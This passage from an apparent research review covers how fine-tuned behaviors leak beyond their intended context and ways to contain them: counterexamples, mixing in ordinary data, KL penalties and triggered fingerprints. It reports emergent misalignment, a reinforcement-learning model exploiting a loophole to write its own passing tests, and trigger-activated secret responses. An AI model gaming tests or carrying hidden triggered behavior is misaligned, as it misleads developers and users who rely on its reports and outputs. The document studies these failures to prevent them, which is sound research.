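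new requirements with $\lceil 1/\varepsilon\rceil$ examples each, plus an equal number of fresh examples from the training requirements. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is 3,506 new requirements with 10 examples each. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of requirements but only doubles the examples per requirement, so precision comes mainly from covering more contexts. When training on some requirements will carry over to new ones is a question that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open, so the framework does not yet give a number of negatives for training.

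### Features that are easy to detect need fewer counterexamples

A model's preference between two features depends partly on how easily it can detect each one. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, call this *extractability*. To measure it, they train a classifier to detect the feature on successively larger blocks of data and add up the bits needed to transmit the correct labels given the classifier's predictions. The faster the classifier learns the feature, the fewer bits are needed. Relative extractability is the number of bits for the shortcut divided by the number for the intended feature, so it is above 1 when the intended feature is easier to detect.

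Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the number 2 appeared. In half of the initial data, both the shortcut and the intended feature were present, and in the other half neither was. The researchers then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the data with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but not the intended feature. When the intended feature was whether a 1 appeared, which is about as easy to detect as the shortcut, replacing 0.1% of the data, or 200 examples, was enough to bring the error on new counterexamples to zero. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is harder to detect and took about a thousand times as many bits as the shortcut, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large share of the data.

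The 0.1% figure counts only the near misses. Half of the initial data contained neither feature, and those examples are generic negatives in the terms used for containment. The experiment therefore shows that a few near misses can be enough when the data already includes many generic negatives, which is very different from adding 0.1% negatives to a dataset of positives.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The intended feature might be whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut might be whether the noun just before the verb is singular. For each of 20 pairs of features, they looked for the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the model was almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99). The more extractable the intended feature was relative to the shortcut, the lower this rate. The rank correlation between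 the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, whose design is the closest of the three to today's chatbots. When the intended feature was more extractable than the shortcut, models often learned it without any counterexamples.

These correlations rest on 20 pairs and a coarse set of rates, and Lovering and colleagues note that they don't establish causation. An experiment that changes how easily a model detects a feature but keeps the task the same would be better evidence. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, come close to this by varying the amount of pretraining. They trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a superficial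 one, such as whether the sentence contains "the," predicted the label equally well. They replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the fine-tuning data with counterexamples.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule overtook the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
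| About 30 billion | Already partway there at 0% |

The change was fairly abrupt in each case, so a researcher who tests only one low rate could wrongly conclude that counterexamples don't work. The rate needed also varied between tasks. In one that set irregular past-tense verbs against title-case spelling, the public RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

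When Warstadt and colleagues trained models with little pretraining only to detect the grammatical features, most could do it almost perfectly. Those models still relied more on the superficial features when both were available. A model that can detect a feature therefore doesn't necessarily use it.

Current models were trained on far more text than RoBERTa, so if the trend holds, they should need even fewer counterexamples to follow a grammatical rule rather than a shortcut. It is less clear that more pretraining helps with arbitrary cues such as session numbers, since little in pretraining would teach a model to use them.

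### Counterexamples in a real dataset

Researchers have also studied a shortcut that arose by accident. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In MNLI, a standard training set with 393,000 examples, the second sentence usually follows if all its words also appear in the first. A model that relies on this pattern will conclude that "the lawyer saw the actor" implies "the actor saw the lawyer." The HANS test set consists of sentence pairs with this overlap, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of them.

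MNLI already contains some counterexamples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727 pairs (0.2% of the data) in which all the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Pretrained models trained on MNLI scored between 62.5% and 77.1% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. Tu and colleagues then removed the pairs that went against the shortcut, starting with those with the most overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did little better than guessing, while removing the same number of random examples made no difference. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so most of the removed pairs must have had only partial overlap, and the 727 full-overlap counterexamples may account for only part of the effect.

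A similar number of counterexamples helped much less on another task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Tu and colleagues found 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings in a set of 364,000 question pairs. The pretrained models scored only 36% to 43% on a test built from such pairs. The sentences in this test are longer and more complex than those in HANS. Models trained directly on each kind of test example quickly reached 100% on HANS, but only about 90% on the question pairs after nearly 12,000 examples. That fits the pattern for extractability, although Tu and colleagues measured sentence length and complexity instead of extractability itself.

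Counterexamples also took longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples leveled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the overall score stops improving may stop before the counterexamples have had most of their effect.

Adding counterexamples can help with cases they don't directly cover. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, swapped the subject and object in MNLI sentences and added 101, 405 or 1,215 of the resulting pairs to 297,000 training examples. With 101, BERT got 53% of the swapped pairs in HANS right, and with 405 it got all of them. With the largest set, accuracy on all the exceptions with full word overlap rose from 28% to 73%, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 84%. Accuracy on sentences with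 relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%, though the added examples contained only swaps. But accuracy on passive sentences barely improved and was still 13%. Tripling the number of added pairs from 405 to 1,215 had only a moderate and inconsistent effect.

The content of the examples also mattered. Pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels, meant to teach the model that word overlap is unreliable, did not improve on the original training set. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT could already represent subjects and objects and only needed examples that required using them, but may not have represented passives well enough for a few examples to help.

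Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found the same kind of variation across several tests. (Their "inoculation" means brief training on counterexamples, not inoculation prompting.) They took trained models and trained them further on a few examples from a test on which the models did badly. For ESIM, an older model, 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap on two tests that added a distracting phrase such as "and true is true." On tests with spelling errors or very long first sentences, further examples made little difference.

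On a test of numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap but made ESIM substantially worse at the original task. ESIM had probably not learned arithmetic, because it could often predict the label from the wording. The second sentence contained "more than" or "less than" in 35% of the test examples, and 95% of those had the same label. Counterexamples that share a pattern like this can replace one shortcut with another.

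Whether a shortcut counts as ruled out can also depend on the test. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, trained a large RoBERTa model on MNLI and tested it on high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. The counterexamples already in MNLI were nearly enough for the model to handle such pairs from MNLI itself (93.6% right), but far from enough for pairs from HANS (56.2%), which uses constructions that are rare in MNLI.

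### Coins, cheese and the share of counterexamples

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else in testing, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at a random location in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further.

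Smaller departures from the usual position can also work. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in one corner of a maze, agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, possibly because the corner was still close to the cheese and they lost little by taking the shortcut.

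Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested much lower shares, from 0.001% to 10%, in simpler mazes. Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be counterexamples when the shortcut was to go to the corner instead of the cheese, but only about 1% when it was to go to a dish on which the cheese usually lay. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. Training that favored the levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score showed it the counterexamples more often, so 1% was enough in the corner maze too.

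They also prove a result that helps explain why the share matters. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and counterexamples make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels. An agent that follows the shortcut perfectly can lose points only on those levels, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training may stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can end with the shortcut. With 1% counterexamples, for instance, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average.

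In these mazes, the share of counterexamples in the training data seems to have mattered more than their number. Ordinary training kept generating new levels, so longer training added distinct counterexamples without changing their share. In the dish maze, training for much longer made the agents only slightly more robust. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for planted documents, where the number predicted learning and the share did not. But their documents taught a model to do something new after a rare trigger, and little else in the data conflicted with that. A counterexample to a shortcut has to compete with all the examples in which the shortcut works.

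### Where the analogy with free-form generation fails

A label contradicts a shortcut outright, but a normal response may be only weak evidence against it. Suppose a model should never put goblins in fantasy stories without the Nerdy prompt, but it could have learned a rule that puts them in 60% of those stories. A story without goblins is 2.5 times as likely under the intended rule as under the wrong one. An ideal statistical learner that starts out undecided would need 8 such stories to consider the intended rule 1,000 times as likely. If the wrong rule puts goblins in only 5% of stories, it would need 135. Fine-tuning is not an ideal learner, but it has a similar difficulty, because a goblin-free story changes a model very little if the model already gave goblins a low probability. Removing the last few percent of leakage may therefore take many more negatives than removing the first half.

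Containment should also be easier in another respect. The classifiers in these experiments had to learn the correct label for a counterexample from scratch. A chat model can usually answer normally outside the intended context before fine-tuning begins, so the negatives only have to preserve that behavior.

The experiments also rely on the developer knowing what the shortcut is and on the behavior staying the same wherever it appears. But emergent misalignment takes a different form outside the training data. Training examples with secure code for a different kind of request would be counterexamples to a rule about when to write insecure code, but they may do little to prevent misaligned answers on other subjects.

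Many cues for a trained behavior are also ones the model should use. Joshi and colleagues distinguish irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as the word "not." Changing the director's name shouldn't change whether a model classifies the review as positive, but removing "not" often should. In the example with three cues, the fantasy theme is necessary but not sufficient. The model has to learn from the negatives to combine it with the other cues, which is harder than learning to ignore it. Joshi and colleagues argue that balancing the data, so that a feature no longer predicts the label by itself, does not make a model's performance independent of a necessary feature like this.

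Some evidence suggests that extractability plays a similar role in generative models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tests Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis for reinforcement learning and reaches the conclusion in its title. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-3 without fine-tuning it. They put 16 labeled examples in the prompt, chosen so that two features explained the labels equally well, and then tested the model on cases where the features disagreed. An instruction-tuned version followed the less standard feature, such as the length of a review instead of its sentiment, 30.5% of the time. Including examples that showed which feature was intended raised this to 51.6%, stating the intended feature in an instruction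 raised it to 54.7%, and explaining each answer raised it to 64.3%. Developers can tell a chat model the intended rule as well as show it examples, whereas a classifier like BERT can learn the rule only from examples.

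## Mixing in ordinary data

Near misses help only if the developer can guess which wrong rules the model might learn. The simplest alternative is to mix generic negatives into the fine-tuning data. They are easy to collect, and the developer doesn't have to predict where the behavior might spread. But they look nothing like the positives, so it isn't obvious that they would stop the behavior from spreading.

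### How ordinary examples push back

Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In the simple model from earlier, one number, $s$, shifts the behavior under every prompt, and another, $c$, matters only when the cue is present. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the current probability of the behavior with the cue and $p_{\text{out}}$ the probability without it. If the negatives have weight λ, a training step changes $s$ in proportion to

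$$(1-p_{\text{in}}) - \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}$$

Positive examples push $s$ up as long as the model sometimes fails to show the behavior in its intended context. Negative examples push $s$ down in proportion to how much the behavior leaks outside that context, which leaves $c$ to produce the behavior.

Negatives therefore do almost nothing until leakage begins, and a small share of them has little effect at first. With λ = 0.05 and 20% leakage, their push is 0.01, which exceeds that of the positives only once the model shows the behavior more than 99% of the time in context. By this calculation, 5% negatives would need a long training run to work, but in some experiments they worked in a single pass through the data.

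OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* suggests one reason. In misaligned models, some internal features were less active than before fine-tuning, and strengthening several of them realigned the models. Ordinary assistant answers may keep those features active during training, although strengthening features in a finished model is not the same as training on such answers.

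### From 1% to 50% ordinary data

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 training examples in each dataset. They treated harmful answers in the training domain as the behavior to learn and misalignment on other subjects as leakage, so a good defense would reduce the leakage without affecting the learned behavior.

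The ordinary data came from WildGuardMix, a public dataset of mostly synthetic conversations, and included only harmless requests. The researchers added 54, 270, 1,080 or 2,700 conversations, equal to 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of the number of harmful examples, and spread them evenly through training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to 24 general questions when the added conversations were a random sample.

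| Model and harmful data | None added | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.01 | 1.38 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 7B, legal | 25.29 | 12.42 | 2.33 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 7B, medical | 19.75 | 12.67 | 4.42 | 3.13 | 0.52 |
| 7B, security | 26.25 | 13.92 | 1.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 32B, code | 4.18 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 32B, legal | 40.83 | 29.62 | 3.21 | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| 32B, medical | 35.42 | 26.75 | 11.33 | 3.17 | 1.29 |
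| 32B, security | 40.83 | 26.09 | 5.26 | 1.54 | 1.67 |

Averaged over the four datasets, the first 270 conversations reduced leakage in the 7B model by 16.6 percentage points, from 18.8% to 2.2%. The next 2,430 reduced it by only 1.7 points. We would expect this if each negative example reduces leakage in proportion to how much remains.

The larger model leaked more and needed more ordinary data. Adding 54 conversations nearly halved the average leakage in the 7B model but reduced it by less than a third in the 32B model. Leakage also depended on the training subject. With 5% ordinary data added, the 32B model still gave misaligned answers 11.33% of the time after medical training, compared with 3.21% after legal training.

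Even with 50% ordinary data, the 7B models gave harmful answers to new questions in the training domain about as often as with none (50.80% versus 51.73% for medicine). In the 32B models, the rate fell by one to five points. By these measures, ordinary data kept the behavior in its intended context and barely weakened it there. But *Conditional misalignment* found that mixing can also leave misalignment that appears only with cues from the training data.

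### The cost in coherence

Random data also affected how often the 7B model answered the general questions incoherently. On average, 18.1% of answers were incoherent with no added data, 12.1% with 1% random data, 18.5% with 5%, 29.6% with 20%, and 26.4% with 50%.

An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned under the usual cutoffs, so more incoherence automatically lowers the misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that such rates can mistake a loss of capability for a change in behavior. The effect is small here. After legal training with 20% random data, 33.39% of the answers were incoherent, but misalignment among the coherent answers still fell from about 33% to about 1%.

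The source of the added answers seems to have caused the problem. Kaczér and colleagues also took random prompts from the same dataset and had the 7B model answer them before fine-tuning. With these on-policy answers, incoherence was between 10% and 15% at every amount of added data, and leakage was nearly as low as with random data. Training on another model's answers moves the fine-tuned model toward that model's wording and format as well as away from harmful behavior, while training on its own answers mostly moves it back toward its original behavior.

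The 32B model handled the outside answers better. Its incoherence was between 7% and 8% with any amount of random data, about the same as with none. On-policy answers still helped, reducing it to 1.8% with 5% added. (For the 7B model, the paper's main table appears to list the on-policy results for 20% added data as those for 5%, so the comparison here uses the full set of results.)

### Choosing examples that misaligned models predict badly

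Some ordinary answers may counteract misalignment more than others. Kaczér and colleagues tried to find the more effective ones by comparing aligned and misaligned models on how well they predict each answer.

They start with several deliberately misaligned models, none of them trained on the harmful dataset that the defense will face. To protect against insecure code, for example, they use models trained on harmful medical, legal and security advice. They then run every candidate, a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens, through each misaligned model and the original aligned one. The average loss per token under a model θ is

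$$L_\theta(q,a)=\frac{-\log P_\theta(a\mid q)}{T}$$

where $P_\theta(a\mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. The loss is high when the model finds the answer surprising. (Its exponential is called perplexity, so this is selection by perplexity gap.) The score of a candidate is

$$g(q,a)=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(q,a)-L_{\text{aligned}}(q,a)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(q,a)+\varepsilon}$$

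where $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss over the misaligned models. The numerator measures how much worse they predict the answer than the aligned model does. Dividing by the aligned model's loss makes the gap relative. Ignoring ε, an answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5, and one with losses of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 1.5, although its absolute gap is smaller. The small constant ε keeps answers with almost no loss under the aligned model from dominating the ranking.

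Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Kaczér and colleagues noticed that adding these refusals made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so they removed any answer whose first ten words included one such as "sorry" or "cannot". They then added the highest-scoring answers that remained.

With 5% added to the legal data, misalignment in the 7B model was 0.79% with selected data, compared with 2.33% with random data and 25.29% with none. The averages over all four datasets show that selection also prevented most of the damage to coherence:

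| Added to the 7B model's data | Random: misaligned / incoherent (%) | Selected: misaligned / incoherent (%) | Own answers: misaligned / incoherent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 / 12.1 | 9.6 / 11.9 | 10.7 / 10.2 |
| 5% | 2.2 / 18.5 | 1.0 / 13.4 | 2.4 / 12.9 |
| 20% | 1.2 / 29.6 | 0.5 / 12.8 | 1.9 / 14.5 |
| 50% | 0.4 / 26.4 | 0.2 / 13.4 | 0.5 / 13.3 |

The evidence that the ranking itself reduces leakage is weaker. With 5% added and the refusals left in, selected data did no better than random data in the 7B model (2.3% leakage versus 2.2%) and clearly worse in the 32B model (11.3% versus 5.2%). Removing the refusals lowered the 32B average to 4.5%, but selected data beat random data on only two of the four datasets. Kaczér and colleagues did not report results for random data without refusals, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from removing them. With 50% added, selection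 looked better in the 32B model, where leakage averaged 0.3%, compared with 1.0% for random data.

All these figures come from single training runs. The paper lists one setting twice, with 2.21% misaligned answers in one place and 2.96% in another, so I would not put much weight on differences of less than one percentage point.

Selection adds little compute for a company that runs many fine-tuning jobs. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with a 7B model takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for 100 fine-tuning runs. A developer with a single job could use the model's own answers, which don't require misaligned models and protect coherence about as well.

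### Why 5% is not a general rule

In other studies, preventing misalignment took far more good data, or a lot of misalignment remained after good data was added. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was incorrect, so three correct answers for every incorrect one did not prevent it. For code, misalignment appeared only when 75% of the answers were incorrect.

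The correct answers in this experiment don't work as negatives for containment, because they answer the same kinds of questions as the incorrect ones. If some health questions get good answers and others get bad ones, with nothing to tell the questions apart, the model can't learn from them where the bad advice should stop, but it can learn this from ordinary conversations on other subjects. Kaczér and colleagues also conclude that general data works better than data from the harmful domain, though they base this on comparing their own results with those of Wang and colleagues, who used a different model and a stricter grader.

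A more direct comparison gives less support to that conclusion. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chats, then replaced a quarter of the bad examples with 1,712 good answers. Misalignment was 23.1% when the good answers were to new medical questions and 21.8% when they were to unrelated questions, on subjects such as bicycles and pets. It was 26.8% when the bad examples were removed and not replaced. The two kinds of good answer reduced the leakage about equally.

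The unrelated answers still have an advantage for containment. The correct medical answers also improved the model's medical advice, which is good if the bad advice got into the data by accident, but not if the bad advice stands in for a behavior the developer wants to keep. When Epifano added good answers to unrelated questions without removing anything, misalignment fell to 22.7% and the quality of the medical advice hardly changed.

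Before any of these changes, Epifano's model gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time, even though half of its training data were ordinary chats. Kaczér and colleagues added at most half as much ordinary data and saw leakage of about 1% or less. The difference might be due to Epifano's different source of ordinary data, lower learning rate, or use of only a rank-1 adapter on one layer. Such an adapter adds a single fixed direction to the layer's output and can vary only its size, which may leave little room to learn both the bad advice and where to give it. These explanations are untested. Epifano also did not report a run without the chats, so we can't tell how much they helped.

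Who wrote the good answers also mattered. When Epifano used the original human answers to the unrelated questions, misalignment was 26.3%, barely better than removing the bad examples alone. Rewriting those answers with a language model brought it down to 21.8%. Developers therefore can't assume that a percentage of ordinary data that works for one dataset will work for another.

The type of request may be a better guide than the subject when choosing which ordinary data to mix in. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on harmful data from three subjects and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks. So if the positives are medical advice, ordinary advice on other subjects would cover the cases where leakage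 is likely to be worst, although Askin and colleagues did not test such a mixture as a defense.

Training can also change a model internally while its misalignment score stays at zero. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. A feature associated with morally questionable characters became more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, well below the share at which misaligned answers appeared in their test.

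### Repairing a model afterward

Developers can also add good data after the harmful training instead of during it. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. According to OpenAI's summary, 30 steps with 120 examples in total reduced misalignment to 0%. After 35 steps on correct health advice, misalignment was 0.5%.

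Repair needs so few examples partly because the positives are no longer in the training data. In the simple model, the positives push $s$ up, so without them even a small set of negatives can bring it down. But the positives also maintain the wanted behavior, so without them the repair data can erase it. Secure code reduced the insecure coding more than health advice did, so unrelated data again seems better for keeping the narrow behavior.

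Askin and colleagues found that the repair data don't have to match the harmful data. Aligned answers from most combinations of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero. Epifano found a larger difference between types of data. Training the model with 28.5% misalignment on 1,712 correct medical answers reduced the rate to about 2.4%, whether or not they answered the questions from the harmful data. Training it on the same number of generic chats reduced the rate only to 14.9%.

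Very fast repairs can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned during the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Epifano's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because he approximately matched the amount of answer text.

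### Penalties for changing the model

Instead of adding examples, a developer can penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. Kaczér and colleagues trained with

$$L(\theta)=L_P(\theta)+\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

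where $\theta_0$ is the original model. They computed the divergence on the fine-tuning examples themselves, so this penalty resists change in exactly the context where the developer wants it. The results for the 7B model trained on medical advice show the consequence:

| Defense | Misaligned on general questions (%) | Harmful answers on medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 51.73 |
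| KL penalty, weight 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| 5% random data | 4.42 | 52.00 |
| 5% selected data | 1.48 | 52.35 |

With a weight of 0.1, the penalty reduced leakage about as much as selected data did, but it also removed nearly a third of the behavior the model was supposed to learn. However, only 0.54% of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent with the penalty, compared with 10.62% with selected data.

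The KL penalty did worst on an arithmetic task that changes the meaning of the operators. In one version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with changed operators, and adding ordinary data barely changed that. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 44.55% with it and 41.60% without it. The answers to those questions are passages copied from a given text, and the original model may already assign them a reasonable probability, whereas it should assign a very low one to 8 in the arithmetic example.

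Kaczér and colleagues also tested other changes to the training method. A penalty on changes to internal activations had almost no effect on leakage. Adding an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that training would shift the parameters less in that direction, reduced leakage by 96.6% on average. But it also weakened the harmful behavior in three of the four training domains. Inoculation prompting was less effective in the 7B model.

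### Applying the penalty only outside the context

A penalty can also apply only where the behavior is unwanted. In the persona-preserving regularization of Zhao and colleagues, the model learns the behavior under a training prompt and pays a penalty for changing its responses when there is no system prompt:

$$L(\theta)=L_P(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot\mid\varnothing,x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid\varnothing,x)\big)\Big]$$

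Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model in training, $x$ is a user message and ∅ means no system prompt. In a replay version, the original model answers messages without a system prompt, and those answers are added to the training data as negatives.

They tested both versions with "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, under which behaviors had leaked badly. In Qwen3-4B, reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7% with the penalty and 9.2% with replay. Under the training prompt, it rose from 69.0% to 74.2% with the penalty and 85.1% with replay. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to about 4% with either method. Protecting the model's responses in one context therefore protected its responses in many others, which fits the idea that all these responses draw on the default persona. More leakage remained in Llama-3.1-8B, where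 reward hacking under other prompts fell from 87.1% to about 25%.

The penalty also worked with the arbitrary cues that had failed to contain harmful financial advice. For all four cues, misalignment fell from 28–49% to 2–5% when the cue was absent and stayed about as common when it was present. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many replayed answers they used, so their results show that replay can contain a behavior but not how much replay a developer needs.

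Replay and the penalty give similar results because they have nearly the same objective. If the negatives are answers $y$ from the original model, the average loss on them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f_0}\big[-\log f_\theta(y)\big]=H(f_0)+D_{\text{KL}}(f_0\,\|\,f_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(f_0)$ measures how varied the original model's answers are, and training can't change it. Minimizing the loss on replayed answers is therefore the same, on average, as minimizing the KL penalty. Replay is noisier because it uses a sample of the original model's answers, while the penalty uses the model's full probabilities.

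This equation also shows why the choice of prompts matters so much. Applying the penalty to the task's prompts is like training on two conflicting answers to each prompt, the new one and the original model's, so the model has to compromise. If the original model almost never gives the new answer, the best compromise gives that answer a probability of about $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% when both terms have equal weight. Applying the penalty outside the intended context pairs the original answers with different prompts, so a flexible enough model can learn the new behavior fully and incur no penalty.

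The conflict alone doesn't fully explain the failure on arithmetic, because at a weight of 0.1 the compromise would still favor the new answer by about ten to one. When an answer has several unfamiliar steps, the penalty can interfere at each one. The penalty may also have slowed learning too much for a single pass through the data.

Restricting the penalty takes more care when the behavior should depend on the subject instead of the system prompt. If a model should behave differently only on medical questions, those questions may also come without a system prompt, and a penalty that covers them would work against the wanted change. The developer then has to apply the penalty to questions on other subjects, so they again have to choose good generic negatives.

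Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty directly in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model define its own passing test. Without a penalty, it exploited the loophole in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt. Both penalties almost eliminated this, but they had different effects on real programming ability. The table gives the averages over four test prompts:

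| Training | Correct solutions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 44.0 |
| With a penalty on the programming task | 40.3 |
| With a penalty only when there is no system prompt | 44.2 |

The restricted penalty kept the whole gain, while the penalty on the task lost most of it. The difference had the same direction under all four prompts, but its size is uncertain because each method had only three runs, and results varied by several points between runs. Even a penalty weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated the hacking under ordinary prompts, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

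The restricted penalty also eliminated reward hacking under the training prompt, so it removed the behavior instead of confining it to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the exploit so rare that reinforcement learning seldom rewarded it. A developer could lose a wanted behavior the same way if the model has to discover it by trial and error. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because the positive examples demonstrate the behavior from the start.

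## Near misses and behaviors tied to a trigger

Generic negatives and penalties can keep a behavior out of unrelated conversations, but such conversations are an easy test of whether a model has learned the right boundary. When the intended context is a subject such as medicine, people may disagree about where it ends. A trigger avoids this problem because the prompt either contains it or doesn't, so researchers can count every misfire.

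### Two kinds of negatives in one training set

The fingerprint in *CTCC*, which responds to a contradiction between two of the user's messages, is trained with both kinds of negative example. The training data consist of 500 dialogues with a contradiction (the trigger set), 500 that begin the same way but continue consistently (the suppression set), and 1,000 ordinary conversations (the normal set). There are three negatives for every positive, and a third of the negatives are near misses.

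The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on this data. All three gave the secret response to every test dialogue with a contradiction and to none of the 200 without one. This is limited evidence about near misses, because only 50 of the 200 were near misses that weren't in the training data. With no misfires in 50 attempts, the true rate on new near misses could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers also found no misfires on 5,000 prompts from Dolly, a public set of instructions, but these are single requests, which give little opportunity for a contradiction between two messages.

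Training the fingerprint in with LoRA did little harm to the models' general ability. Llama 2's average score on 19 standard tasks rose from 0.536 to 0.541, and the other two models also improved slightly. Training all of Llama 2's parameters on the same data lowered its average to 0.505.

The near misses may well explain the lack of misfires, but *CTCC* includes no training run without them. The closest comparison is with fingerprints whose only negatives were ordinary data.

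### Fingerprints with only generic negatives

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a much smaller training set, with 10 secret keys and five ordinary instructions for each key, or 60 examples in total. The ordinary instructions were meant to keep the model from producing nonsense after such unusual training. The researchers used this five-to-one ratio throughout and note that it may not be the best, so their results don't show how much ordinary data a fingerprint needs.

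They then fine-tuned four fingerprinted models on three public datasets each, as a later user might, and tested the 12 resulting models. None gave the secret response to ordinary prompts, so a test with those alone would have missed that four of the models gave it to false keys resembling the real ones, at rates of 0.9%, 0.9%, 19.6% and 35.7%.

The two highest rates came from Llama 2 models with further training on Dolly. After training on a different dataset instead, the same two fingerprinted models never misfired on false keys. Later training can therefore affect which inputs set off a triggered behavior, even when that training has nothing to do with the trigger. The comparison covers only the models after further training, so it's unclear whether Dolly increased the misfires or the other dataset reduced them.

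In its own comparison, *CTCC* reports a false activation rate of 2.4% for Instructional Fingerprinting and up to 10% for HashChain, a fingerprint trained on 10 questions and their secret answers. We would expect this order if generic negatives help and near misses help more. But the methods also differ in their triggers and in how many examples they use, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the negatives.

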